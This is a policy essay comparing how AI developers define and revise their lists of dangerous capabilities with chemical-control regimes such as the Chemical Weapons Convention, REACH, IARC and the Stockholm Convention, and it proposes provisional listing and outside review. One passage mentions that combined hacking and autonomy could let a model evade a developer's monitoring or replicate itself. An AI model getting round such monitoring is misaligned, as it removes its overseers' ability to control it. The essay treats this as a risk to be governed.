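Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, legitimate use decides which schedule a chemical belongs on, and so how strict the controls are, but it doesn't exempt the chemical from being listed. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, so it is on Schedule 3, which lets factories keep using it in bulk under lighter supervision.

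By the standard of the Chemical Weapons Convention, nearly everything on the AI lists would be on Schedule 3, which covers chemicals with large-scale commercial uses. Attackers and security engineers use the same skill to find security holes, and OpenAI describes the benefits as well as the dangers of each of its Tracked Categories. A company that followed the treaty's approach would never leave a capability off its list because customers value it. It would take that value into account when designing safeguards, for example by giving vetted security firms fuller access than the general public.

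The Chemical Weapons Convention can set more exact thresholds than an AI developer can, because chemicals can be measured by weight and hacking ability has no comparable unit. For example, laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes don't have to declare them.

The general purpose criterion is also easier to apply to people than to models. A prosecutor can establish what somebody intended to do with a nerve agent, but a developer that releases a general-purpose model intends thousands of uses and can foresee only some of the unintended ones. For AI, the rule would have to depend on what the developer knows. A developer that learns its model can cause severe harm should have to act as though the capability were on the list.

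### The first change to the schedules

States did not alter the schedules for more than two decades after the convention took effect. An attempted murder in March 2018 changed their minds. Someone poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in the English town of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

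Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of poison. The omission did less damage than it might have, because the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon. But nobody had to declare the agents or let inspectors see where they were made.

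In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia, which denies any part in the attack, responded with its own five-part proposal. The fifth part failed because several states doubted that the chemicals in it met the guidelines, and the OPCW's technical staff concluded that they did not. Russia objected to the joint proposal, then dropped the fifth part in September 2019. In November the member states adopted the joint proposal and the rest of Russia's by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, the OPCW's director-general called this the first update in the annex's history.

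The guidelines were useful here even though they only have to be "taken into account". Relations between the two sides were terrible, and accepting each other's whole list would have been an easy way to reach a deal. Written criteria gave the states a reason to reject one part of what Russia proposed without rejecting all of it.

Russia also succeeded in adding a group of nerve agents called carbamates, which the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. They had less of a history than the Novichoks and were added mainly because of their toxicity. A rule requiring chemicals to meet every criterion might well have excluded them.

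The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, but one of the new entries covered only a single Novichok. Costanzi and Koblentz warned that someone could make a close relative that was not on the schedule, and they recommended listing the whole family. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, apparently with a Novichok that the schedules did not cover. An AI developer should likewise define its categories broadly, because an entry for one kind of attack encourages people to try a slightly different one.

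### "Equivalent level of concern" in REACH

Article 57 of REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, defines substances of very high concern. Its first five points cover substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and those that persist and build up in living things. Point (f) is a catch-all under which regulators can identify other substances, case by case, when there is "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" that give rise to an equivalent level of concern.

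A regulator using point (f) has to show that a substance can have serious effects and that these are as worrying as those of the substances in the other five points. ClientEarth lists factors that the EU's courts have accepted as evidence of equivalent concern:

- effects that are irreversible or slow to appear
- a lower quality of life
- wider consequences for society
- the impossibility of establishing a safe dose

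A regulator need not show all of these and may use others. Information about use and exposure is optional. ClientEarth reads the judgments as requiring only that serious effects be possible, which is hard to reconcile with the word "probable" in Article 57. By February 2020, every attempt to annul a European Chemicals Agency decision under that article in court had failed.

The General Court (2025), which hears companies' challenges to EU agencies, confirmed this broad reading in a case about melamine, a chemical used in tableware and laminates. It rejected the manufacturers' argument that melamine's persistence and ability to travel through the environment were not hazards, since they only determine where the substance ends up. The court held that several effects may be serious together even if none is serious alone, and that a substance doesn't have to meet the criteria of the first five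 points.

The ruling on combinations is worth copying. OpenAI mostly assesses capabilities one by one, and its definition of autonomous replication requires the severe harm to occur without any capability from a Tracked Category. So a model that was fairly good at both hacking and copying itself might fall below both thresholds, though together these abilities could make it very hard to stop. OpenAI recognises one such combination, hacking with long-range autonomy, which it thinks could let a model get past the company's monitoring.

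A catch-all criterion is useful only if regulators use it, and that can take years. *Identification of Substances of Very High Concern (SVHC)* (2015) examined whether substances that damage the nervous system could qualify under point (f), the catch-all in REACH. A committee of the member states first approved such a substance, the solvent n-hexane, in December 2025, according to EU Transition Pathways' *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights*. Two months later n-hexane joined the candidate list, the first stage of control under REACH, according to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026). Ten years is a long delay even for chemicals, and a catch-all that slow would not work for AI.

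This wide discretion is tolerable partly because listing has mild immediate consequences. A place on the candidate list obliges companies to pass on information, but a ban would need further decisions. An AI developer could likewise admit a capability to its lower tier for being "as worrying as something already on the list", as long as it compared the capability in writing to a named category. That test would be too loose for deciding to halt development.

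### Requiring every criterion or weighing them

A capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a Tracked Category. The guidelines for the chemical weapons schedules are instead weighed together, so a strong case on one can make up for a weak case on another. How much this difference matters depends on how reliably people can apply the criteria.

Suppose assessors correctly judge that a dangerous capability meets a given criterion 80% of the time, and wrongly judge that a harmless one does 20% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes on the five criteria are independent. A dangerous capability then has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five and a 74% chance (0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) of passing at least four. The last two columns of the table assume 100 candidates, of which 10 are dangerous.

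| Rule | Dangerous capability listed | Harmless capability listed | Dangerous ones missed, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 33% | 0.03% | 6.7 | 0.03 |
| At least four | 74% | 0.7% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| At least three | 94% | 5.8% | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Severity, and at least three of the other four | 66% | 0.5% | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Under the conjunctive rule, assessors who are right four times out of five on each criterion miss two out of three dangerous capabilities. To catch 90%, they would have to be right about 98% of the time on each criterion. Requiring only four criteria catches about four more dangerous capabilities and adds roughly half a false alarm, which is worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than seven times as bad as a miss. Requiring only three catches another two and adds between four and five more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if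 a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, which many people would accept for a capability that could kill thousands.

In practice the judgments are unlikely to be independent, because the same committee usually applies all five criteria, often using the same threat model. An assessor who finds the scenario far-fetched will probably score it low on several of them.

| How the judgments are related | Dangerous: passes all five | Dangerous: passes at least four | Harmless: passes all five | Harmless: passes at least four |
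|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 74% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Half the time, one overall impression decides all five | 56% | 77% | 10% | 10% |
| One overall impression always decides all five | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Mistakes never coincide | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If an assessor's overall impression determines the score on every criterion, five criteria provide no more information than one. The conjunctive rule, which requires a capability to meet every criterion, then misses fewer capabilities than it would with independent scores, but it also loses its protection against false alarms, and the choice between the rules makes little difference. Having a different assessor score each criterion would make the scores somewhat more independent.

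The bottom row shows the opposite extreme, where a dangerous capability fails each of the five criteria a fifth of the time and never fails two at once, so it always fails exactly one. The conjunctive rule would then miss every dangerous capability, while a rule requiring four of the five would catch them all. Real criteria won't fit this pattern exactly, but meeting some of OpenAI's criteria makes others harder to meet. The newer a harm is, the fewer past cases there are for tracing its causal pathway or building a test. Harms that people feel immediately also tend to be familiar, such as explosions and blackouts, which makes novelty harder to show.

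The calculation treats every criterion as an imperfect sign of some underlying danger, which suits plausibility and measurability but not severity. Severity is part of what "dangerous" means, so a capability that could never do much harm shouldn't be listed because it scores well on everything else. The last rule in the first table therefore requires severity and weighs the other criteria. It catches twice as many dangerous capabilities as OpenAI's rule and wrongly lists about one in every 200 harmless candidates.

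### Essential and contributing characteristics

The European code is structured like that last rule. Its three essential characteristics are compulsory, and the six contributing ones, which include speed and irreversibility, only add to the case. When the code's meaning is in doubt, signatories should go by the probability and severity of the harm. They should also consider how fast people are adopting models and how fast the models are improving, so a company can't wait for a risk to mature before identifying it.

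The code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics are enough or how much each one counts. Two companies could assess the same risk honestly and disagree, and one that wanted to avoid a duty could easily choose weights that let it. The states that rejected Russia's fifth proposal had the same freedom under the treaty's guidelines, but they were checking one another, whereas a company applying the code makes the first judgment about itself. The company should at least fix the weights before it considers a particular risk and publish the score on each characteristic.

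One of the essential characteristics of a systemic risk is that it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises with each new generation of models. A capability that was exceptional in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027, and on a literal reading the risk could stop being systemic just as the capability became widely available. This doesn't affect the four specified risks, which automatically count as systemic. For other risks, a fixed comparison date would avoid the problem, as OpenAI's use of 2021 does.

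## Who proposes, who decides and on what record

Even precise criteria leave room for judgement, so a risk list also depends on who can propose an entry, who decides on it and what they have to publish. IARC leaves classification to independent scientists. Under the Stockholm Convention, a committee of experts assesses the science and governments make the final decision. AI companies usually propose, assess and decide on entries themselves.

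### IARC's procedure

Members of the public have been able to nominate agents to IARC since 2003. Nominators must declare their interests. Under its guidance, IARC selects agents that people are exposed to and that are known or suspected to cause cancer (IARC, 2018).

An advisory group reviews the nominations about every five years. The latest group met in March 2024 and considered more than 200 agents (IARC, 2024). Its 28 independent scientists came from 22 countries and gave agents high, medium or no priority, according to Utrecht University's *IARC Monographs establish their priorities for carcinogenicity evaluations* (2024). The group publishes its reasons. IARC then chooses from the recommended agents, but can bypass the queue if a new hazard looks urgent.

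A separate working group of experts evaluates the agents. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the agency announces the agents about a year before the meeting and asks for data and experts. Two months before the meeting, it publishes the names and declared interests of everyone attending, so that outsiders can report undeclared interests. It publishes a summary of the results within two to four weeks of the meeting and the full volume after about nine months.

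What people may do at the meeting depends on their role:

| | Discuss the evidence | Write about the cancer evidence | Decide the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group members, chosen for expertise and lack of conflicts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialists, who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest | Yes | No | No |
| Representatives of health agencies | When the chair allows | No | No |
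| Observers | When the chair allows | No | No |
| IARC staff | Yes | When asked | No, but they explain the rules |

IARC's guidelines for observers say they may not lobby the experts, buy them drinks or sit with them at lunch. People who spend eight days in the same building have plenty of chances to influence each other. The working group also has to guard against its own members' interests, so someone with no connection to a study leads the discussion of it, and members should avoid paid work related to the agents under review until the volume is published.

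The group tries to reach consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. It publishes its reasons but not its drafts, because IARC thinks drafts would mislead readers about the group's conclusions.

The American Chemistry Council wants IARC to put its assessments through public comment and independent peer review before they become final. That request is reasonable, since people can point out factual errors without having a vote. The council also complains that IARC limits experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status. That complaint is weaker, because experts with a conflict of interest can still contribute as invited specialists, and a company's employees shouldn't help decide whether its product causes cancer.

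### The Stockholm Convention's three stages

Only a member of the treaty can propose a chemical. The treaty's secretariat checks that the proposal is complete, then passes it to a review committee of 31 experts nominated by governments. The committee works in three stages.

It first screens the chemical against criteria in the Stockholm Convention's *Annex D*:

| Property | Numerical criterion | Other ways to meet it |
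|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over two months in water, or over six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that it lasts long enough to matter |
| Bioaccumulation (build-up in living things) | Over 5,000 times as concentrated in aquatic species as in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air over two days, if models or chemical properties suggest that it travels by air | Measurements far from where it was released |
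| Harm | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data suggesting it |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to break down. If a chemical's half-life in soil is six months, a sixteenth of it remains after two years. Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, than in water. A value of 5 means that the chemical is 100,000 times as concentrated in the octanol as in the water.

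The treaty requires the committee to apply these criteria flexibly. That matters because the numerical thresholds reflect what worried people when they wrote them. The bioaccumulation criterion, for instance, reflects 1990s concern about animals at the top of the food chain. A chemical that reaches remote places and does harm without building up in animals could fail the numerical test, but the committee can still admit it for other reasons, such as high toxicity. Numerical thresholds for AI will need a similar alternative, because people will write them with today's threats in mind.

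In the second stage, the committee prepares a risk profile and decides whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. In the third, it evaluates options for controlling the chemical, including their costs and the available substitutes. It then makes a recommendation, and member governments decide at a conference held every two years.

The committee considers costs only after concluding that the chemical needs global action. An expensive substitute can therefore justify an exemption or a slower phase-out, but not a finding that the chemical is harmless. An AI developer could follow the same order by publishing its judgement of the hazard before anyone estimates what the safeguards would cost or how long they would delay a release.

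Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty can't stop a proposal at the second stage, and governments must make the final decision "in a precautionary manner". If the committee sets a proposal aside, the government that made it can resubmit it with more information, and if the committee refuses again, that government can ask the conference to overrule the committee. This makes a mistaken rejection easier to correct than at a company where outsiders have no right to a second hearing.

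### Chlorpyrifos, from proposal to ban

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that Dow Chemical first produced commercially in 1965. Farmers use it on crops from cotton to wheat, and factories make around 50,000 tonnes a year, according to *Chlorpyrifos Risk management evaluation* (2024), a draft written for the committee. The draft and the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) give most of the dates of its listing:

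| Date | Step | Months since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The European Union proposes a ban | |
| January 2022 | The committee finds that chlorpyrifos meets the screening criteria | 7 |
| September 2022 | The committee postpones its decision on the risk profile | 8 |
| October 2023 | The committee adopts the profile and supports global action | 13 |
| September 2024 | The committee recommends a listing with exemptions | 11 |
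| May 2025 | The member governments agree to the listing | 8 |
| December 2025 | The United Nations formally notifies them | 7 |
| December 2026 | The listing takes effect, except in countries that opt out | 12 |

By October 2023, the Stockholm Convention's conference of governments had adopted every listing that the convention's scientific committee had recommended, according to *POPRC-19*. But the governments deferred much less to the committee on exemptions, which it also examines.

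Governments agreed to 22 exemptions for chlorpyrifos, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. These cover particular pests on 18 crops, plus locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks and insects that attack wooden foundations. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) reports that governments introduced many exemptions during the final talks, although the committee had not considered many of them necessary. Some countries said they had no proven alternatives and worried about their food supply. They may have been right, but their requests came too late for the committee to check.

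At the same conference, governments reopened an existing listing for the first time. In 2023 they had banned UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, after the airline industry assured the committee that it was already moving to alternatives. The industry was wrong, and the governments added an exemption after the chemical turned up in parts for nearly 4,000 aircraft. A committee that depends on companies for information should check what they tell it, particularly claims that a restriction won't cause trouble.

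The chlorpyrifos case also shows how much voting rules matter. Days after governments agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention, they failed to agree even to exchange information about trade in it under another treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. A few countries had also blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention for years, although governments agreed that it met all the criteria. Under the Stockholm Convention, a country that can't accept a listing has a year to opt out, so it has less reason to block everyone else. If AI companies ever maintain a common list, letting a company opt out publicly, with reasons, would be better than giving each one a veto.

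### How the AI frameworks change

OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The governance framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators has more detailed rules. The advisory group, executive leadership and five senior officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose changes. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs to remain adequate.

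OpenAI presents material changes to its framework "for oversight" to a safety committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, and it reassesses the framework at least once a year. The framework doesn't specify who gives final approval, and it gives outsiders no right to propose a change.

Some of these duties come from California's Senate Bill 53. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material modification. The developer makes the first judgement about what is material. OpenAI's 30-day commitment applies to its governance framework, not to the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could drop another Tracked Category without giving reasons and not break that commitment.

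Under the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company that updates its framework must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. It must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the update within five business days. It must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident or near miss. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following year.

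The code comes closer than OpenAI's rules to allowing outside nominations. When a company looks for systemic risks, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and an independent scientific panel. But the company still decides whether a risk outside the four specified ones is systemic.

| | IARC | Stockholm Convention | OpenAI's governance framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
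| Who can propose an entry | Anyone | Any member of the treaty | Senior staff and the advisory group | The company, which must consider official information |
| Who judges the hazard | Independent scientists | Experts nominated by governments | OpenAI | The company |
| Who decides | The same scientists | Member governments | OpenAI, final approver not specified | The company, except for the four specified risks |
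| Who sees the reasons | The public | The public | The public, within 30 days of a material change | The AI Office, within five business days |

Companies that have signed the code also meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how to use information from released models to assess risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office also warned companies about clauses that let them move ahead because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system, saying they should use these only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has such a clause. The taskforce could help companies interpret the code consistently, but it is a forum for discussion and doesn't decide what goes on anyone's list.

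### Company control and outside control

A developer can add a capability to its list in a day and test a model months before outsiders know it exists. When OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra in August 2026 on preliminary evidence, an outside panel might still have been negotiating access. Company staff also know what they plan to build next, and the European code uses this knowledge by requiring companies to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk.

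Companies are less suited to deciding what to leave out, because they have a reason to keep their lists short. Each company also judges separately, which may partly explain why harmful manipulation is on Google DeepMind's list but not on Anthropic's or Meta's. An outside panel would apply one standard to every company and would lose nothing if a release were delayed.

An outside panel for AI would have trouble finding members. Many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that make them, or recently did. A strict rule on conflicts of interest could leave the panel knowing little about current models, while a lax one could fill it with people sympathetic to the companies. IARC's use of invited specialists is a good compromise. A company's researchers could explain how a model works and answer questions, then leave the room before the panel grades the hazard.

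Secrecy is also a bigger problem than it is for chemicals. IARC generally relies on published studies, so anyone can check its work, but nobody should publish a full test of whether a model can design a pathogen. The panel would have to see the complete results in confidence and publish its grades, its reasons and as much of the evidence as it safely could. It would also need a legal right to the results, or a company could withhold the unfavourable ones.

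It is probably best to divide the work between the company, an outside panel and the regulator. The company should be able to add an entry immediately, on its own authority, because a mistaken addition is easy to reverse. The panel should grade the evidence and be able to add entries the company has overlooked. The company and its regulator can then decide which safeguards are proportionate. Removing an entry should require the panel's agreement, because the company's interests are most likely to distort its judgement about removals.

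### Is the chemical timetable too slow?

The governments took 47 months to agree to list chlorpyrifos, and the listing takes effect 66 months after the proposal. At the same pace, a new AI category proposed in September 2023, when the first companies published their lists, would get a decision in August 2027.

Some reviews take much longer. The committee reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, for ten years before it recommended listing them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

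Much of this time is spent waiting for meetings. The committee meets about once a year, so postponing the risk profile for chlorpyrifos by one meeting added 13 months. The conference meets every two years, and countries then have another year to opt out. IARC's experts, by contrast, finish their discussions in about eight days, after a year of preparation. An AI panel that met every month could go through the same three stages in perhaps three to six months, because the stages don't require long gaps between them.

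Six months is still a long time in AI, but a rushed panel would make more mistakes. The alternative is to act on a serious concern immediately and finish the assessment afterwards.

### How a provisional listing would work

A provisional listing would put a capability on the list for a fixed period while a panel grades the evidence. The following rules are a proposal:

1. Anyone may submit a candidate, with a description of how it could lead to severe harm. A named official at the company must reply in writing within two weeks.
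2. If the route to harm is credible and severe, the official lists the capability for six months. An outside panel can do the same if the official refuses.
3. During that time, the company tests new models for the capability, monitors its use and adds temporary safeguards where access is widest. It doesn't have to halt development unless the tests reveal an immediate danger.
4. Before the six months are over, the panel grades the evidence and publishes its decision to list the capability fully, move it to a lower tier or drop it.
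5. The panel may extend the listing once, by six months, and must publish its reasons.
6. The listing does not expire if the company has failed to run the agreed tests.

Without the last rule, a company could get rid of a listing by doing nothing. But if provisional entries never expired, the list would fill up with suspicions that nobody had investigated. The expiry date gives the panel a deadline, and the condition about tests gives the company a reason to cooperate.

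A body should require less evidence for a provisional listing than for a full one, because the duties are lighter. To use invented figures, suppose six months of provisional duties cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the hazard is real. The listing is then worthwhile if the hazard has more than a 50/1,000, or 5%, chance of being real. If a full listing cost $500 million over the same period and prevented the same damage, the chance would have to be above 50%.

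Under the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, a chemical stays listed, but an exemption for its use ends on a set date unless a country asks for more time. In 2025, South Korea obtained four more years, until June 2030, for fire-fighting foams containing PFOA and related chemicals. Whoever wants to keep using the chemical has to make the case, which would also be a good rule for a company that wants to release a model before the panel has finished.

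American drug law comes closer to provisional listing. The government can place a new drug under the strictest controls for two years, with a possible one-year extension, while it considers permanent controls. But such temporary measures tend to last. The government used this power in February 2018 for a family of drugs related to fentanyl, and Congress kept extending the temporary controls until it made them permanent in July 2025. An AI scheme should therefore limit extensions and have the panel decide on them, rather than the company or the official who listed the capability.

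### Signs of a bad procedure

The easiest fault to spot is a change to the list without published reasons. A company that announces that a capability "does not meet the criteria" should also specify which criterion it fails, what evidence the company relied on and what finding would change the decision. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether new evidence should reopen the decision, and a year later the company's own staff may not remember the reasons for it.

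A second fault is the lack of a named decision-maker. If a framework assigns proposals to one group and oversight to another but leaves final approval unassigned, each group can assume that the other has examined the difficult part. The record should name the person or body that approved the change and anyone who advised against it. IARC lists all the participants in each volume with their affiliations, so readers know who was responsible.

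A change to the list shortly before a product release also deserves suspicion, especially if the new model would have triggered safeguards under the old list. The timing may have an innocent explanation, because staff often discover that a category works badly when they test a new model against it. A company can avoid this suspicion by assessing each model under the list in force when its testing began, so that any removal applies only to later models.

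The current rules don't prevent a company from removing a category shortly before it releases a model. Under the Californian rule, a company could remove the category the day before the release and publish its reasons four weeks later. The European code requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, though it is less clear whether this applies to later updates. A better rule would require the company to publish its reasons early enough for outsiders to respond before a removal takes effect.

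## Reviewing, downgrading and removing an entry

Scientific bodies seldom take a substance off a list of carcinogens. The National Toxicology Program has removed nine from the US Report on Carcinogens since the first edition in 1980, and the report still has 256 listings. The program publishes its reasons in an appendix. It removed three because no US residents were exposed to them and four because the evidence was too weak. The other two, saccharin and ethyl acrylate, went through longer formal reviews.

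Those two reviews and two decisions from elsewhere illustrate four different grounds for removing or downgrading an entry:

| Substance | Ground | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | It causes tumours in rats in a way that does not apply to people | IARC 1999, US 2000, California 2001 |
| Ethyl acrylate | People are unlikely to swallow harmful amounts for long | US 2000 |
| Coffee | Better studies did not confirm the link with cancer | IARC 2016 |
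| Titanium dioxide powder | The original decision was legally flawed | EU courts 2022 and 2025 |

### Saccharin

The US listed the sweetener saccharin in 1981 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. The results were consistent only when saccharin made up at least 3% of the rats' diet. For a person who eats a kilogram of food a day, that would be 30 grams of saccharin, about as sweet as 9 kilograms of sugar.

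Researchers later worked out how the tumours arose. Rats on this diet produce a lot of dilute urine that is high in sodium and not very acidic. Crystals form in the urine and damage the lining of the bladder, and the cells that multiply to repair it can become cancerous. Male rats are especially vulnerable, possibly because their urine contains so much protein. The National Toxicology Program concluded that these conditions would not be expected in people, and studies of people had found no consistent link with bladder cancer.

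The decision to remove saccharin was close. The Calorie Control Council, an industry group, had asked for the removal, and most of the programme's reviewers agreed. But one advisory panel voted 4 to 3 to keep the listing, according to CancerNetwork's *Panel Says Keep Saccharin ‘Anticipated’ Carcinogen*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected in *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that animal studies had also found cancers in other organs, including the lungs and ovaries. The programme conceded that it could not exclude a small risk for heavy users.

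According to OEHHA's *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001 as Known to the State* (2001), IARC had already moved saccharin to Group 3 in 1999 because rat and human urine differ. California removed saccharin from its list on 6 April 2001. OEHHA explains that the state had listed it only because IARC and the US programme did, so it had no basis for keeping the entry once both had dropped saccharin.

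Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute that issued the US report, called the original listing "a prudent, protective step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. He was probably right, because nobody knew in 1981 why the rats got tumours. Removing an entry doesn't have to mean that the people who added it were careless.

This is the most convincing of the four grounds because it explains the old result. If a new study had found no tumours, nobody would have known which study to believe. In the AI equivalent, a model would break into a simulated company network, and testers would later discover that somebody had left the administrator's password in a file. That discovery would justify removing the entry only if it explained all the evidence for the hazard and the model then failed to break into a corrected network.

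### Ethyl acrylate

Manufacturers use ethyl acrylate in paints and latex products and as a food flavouring. The US listed it in 1989 because it caused tumours in the forestomachs of rats and mice. People don't have a forestomach, and the researchers had put the chemical directly into the animals' stomachs through a tube, at concentrations that badly irritated the tissue. Studies found no such tumours in animals that inhaled it, drank it in water or had it painted on their skin.

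The programme removed ethyl acrylate in 2000 at the request of a manufacturers' group. EPA's *Ethyl Acrylate* (2016) gives two reasons: the tumours appeared only at concentrations that severely injured the stomach, and people are unlikely to swallow that much over a long period. The smell also discourages exposure, since people can detect ethyl acrylate at about 0.5 parts per billion, a ten-thousandth of the recommended workplace limit.

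Some of the evidence was still concerning. Painters in an unventilated room had breathed more than the recommended limit. In one group of factory workers, exposure was associated with cancers of the colon and rectum, although two groups hired later had no excess of these cancers. The National Toxicology Program thought that this study could neither establish nor rule out a causal link.

AIHA's *IARC Classifies Six Substances* reports that IARC's experts still judged ethyl acrylate "possibly carcinogenic to humans" in 2018. The two lists can differ even if both bodies interpret the animal studies the same way, because only the American body takes exposure into account.

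Low exposure is a risky reason to remove an AI capability from the list, because exposure stops being low as soon as somebody steals the model's weights. Anyone who removes an entry for this reason should state the fact the decision depends on and name someone to check regularly that it is still true.

### Coffee

In 1991 IARC classified coffee as possibly carcinogenic because of a suspected link with bladder cancer. In 2016 a panel of 23 scientists found no conclusive evidence that drinking coffee causes cancer, and IARC moved coffee down to Group 3 (IARC, 2016).

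Most of the early studies compared people with bladder cancer to other hospital patients. The researchers asked about coffee only after the diagnosis, when the illness could have affected the answers, as IARC explains in its full assessment. According to IARC (2018), an even bigger problem was that many studies did not adequately account for smoking, which causes bladder cancer and is common among coffee drinkers.

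Suppose, using invented figures, that smoking triples the risk of bladder cancer and coffee has no effect. If 60% of coffee drinkers smoke but only 30% of other people do, coffee drinkers will have (0.6 × 3 + 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 1.375 times the risk of everyone else. A study that ignored smoking would appear to show that coffee raises the risk by about 38%.

If people who choose to use an AI model write better malicious software than people who don't, the model may be helping them, or better programmers may be more likely to use it. A study that assigns people to the model at random can distinguish between these explanations. If several such studies found no benefit, a company would have good reason to reconsider an entry it had based on the weaker comparison between users and non-users.

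IARC reminded the public that moving coffee to Group 3 did not prove it safe, according to PBS's *WHO says no conclusive evidence that coffee causes cancer*. The same panel classified very hot drinks, including coffee, as probably carcinogenic because they may harm the throat. The panel therefore replaced a broad concern about coffee with a narrower one about temperature. A company reviewing a broad AI category should also check whether part of it still deserves an entry.

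### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency preferred the weaker "suspected" category, and the European Commission adopted that classification in 2019 for powders with enough very fine particles. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment challenged the classification in court.

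The General Court annulled the classification on 23 November 2022 for two reasons (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019*, 2022). The first was that the committee had made a manifest error in judging the main study behind the classification to be reliable. If animals inhale so much dust that it overloads their lungs, the overload may cause their tumours. The committee had estimated the overload using the density of separate particles, but the particles tend to clump together, and clumps are less dense. For example, 4 milligrams of dust at 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre fills 1 cubic millimetre of lung, but clumps half as dense would fill 2 cubic millimetres.

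The second reason was that the law allows this classification only for substances with an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The court took this to mean a property that a substance has "in and of itself". It held that titanium dioxide did not qualify because it was a hazard only as particles of a certain size, in quantities large enough to overload the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the annulment on narrower grounds (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). It held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, which was a scientific question. But it also held that the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors,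 and that this was enough to annul the classification. The Court of Justice did not examine the argument about intrinsic properties, so it neither approved nor rejected the General Court's interpretation.

Neither court decided that titanium dioxide is harmless. The committee might have reached the same conclusion if it had taken the clumping into account. So when a court or an auditor finds this kind of flaw in an AI listing, the body responsible should make the decision again and list the capability provisionally in the meantime. It can also reduce the risk of a challenge by recording each serious objection to a study and how it answered that objection.

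### Written rules for removal

Shortly before saccharin's removal, the US government broadened its criteria to take account of how a substance causes cancer, and in 1996 it introduced a formal procedure for reviewing removals. A body that changes its criteria should apply the new ones to every entry and publish the results. Otherwise, it will review only the entries that somebody has a commercial reason to challenge.

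The main written rules set different conditions:

| Scheme | Condition for removal | Additional protection |
|---|---|---|
| US Report on Carcinogens | The data no longer meet the current listing criteria | Scientific review groups and a published explanation |
| California, chemicals listed by the state's experts | The experts decide to remove the chemical after a substantial change in the evidence | Public comment, a public meeting and a check for other grounds |
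| REACH, substances that need authorisation | New information shows that the substance no longer meets the entry criteria | The same formal procedure as for adding a substance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No significant risk remains, and removal does not reduce overall protection | Parliament or the Council can block the decision |

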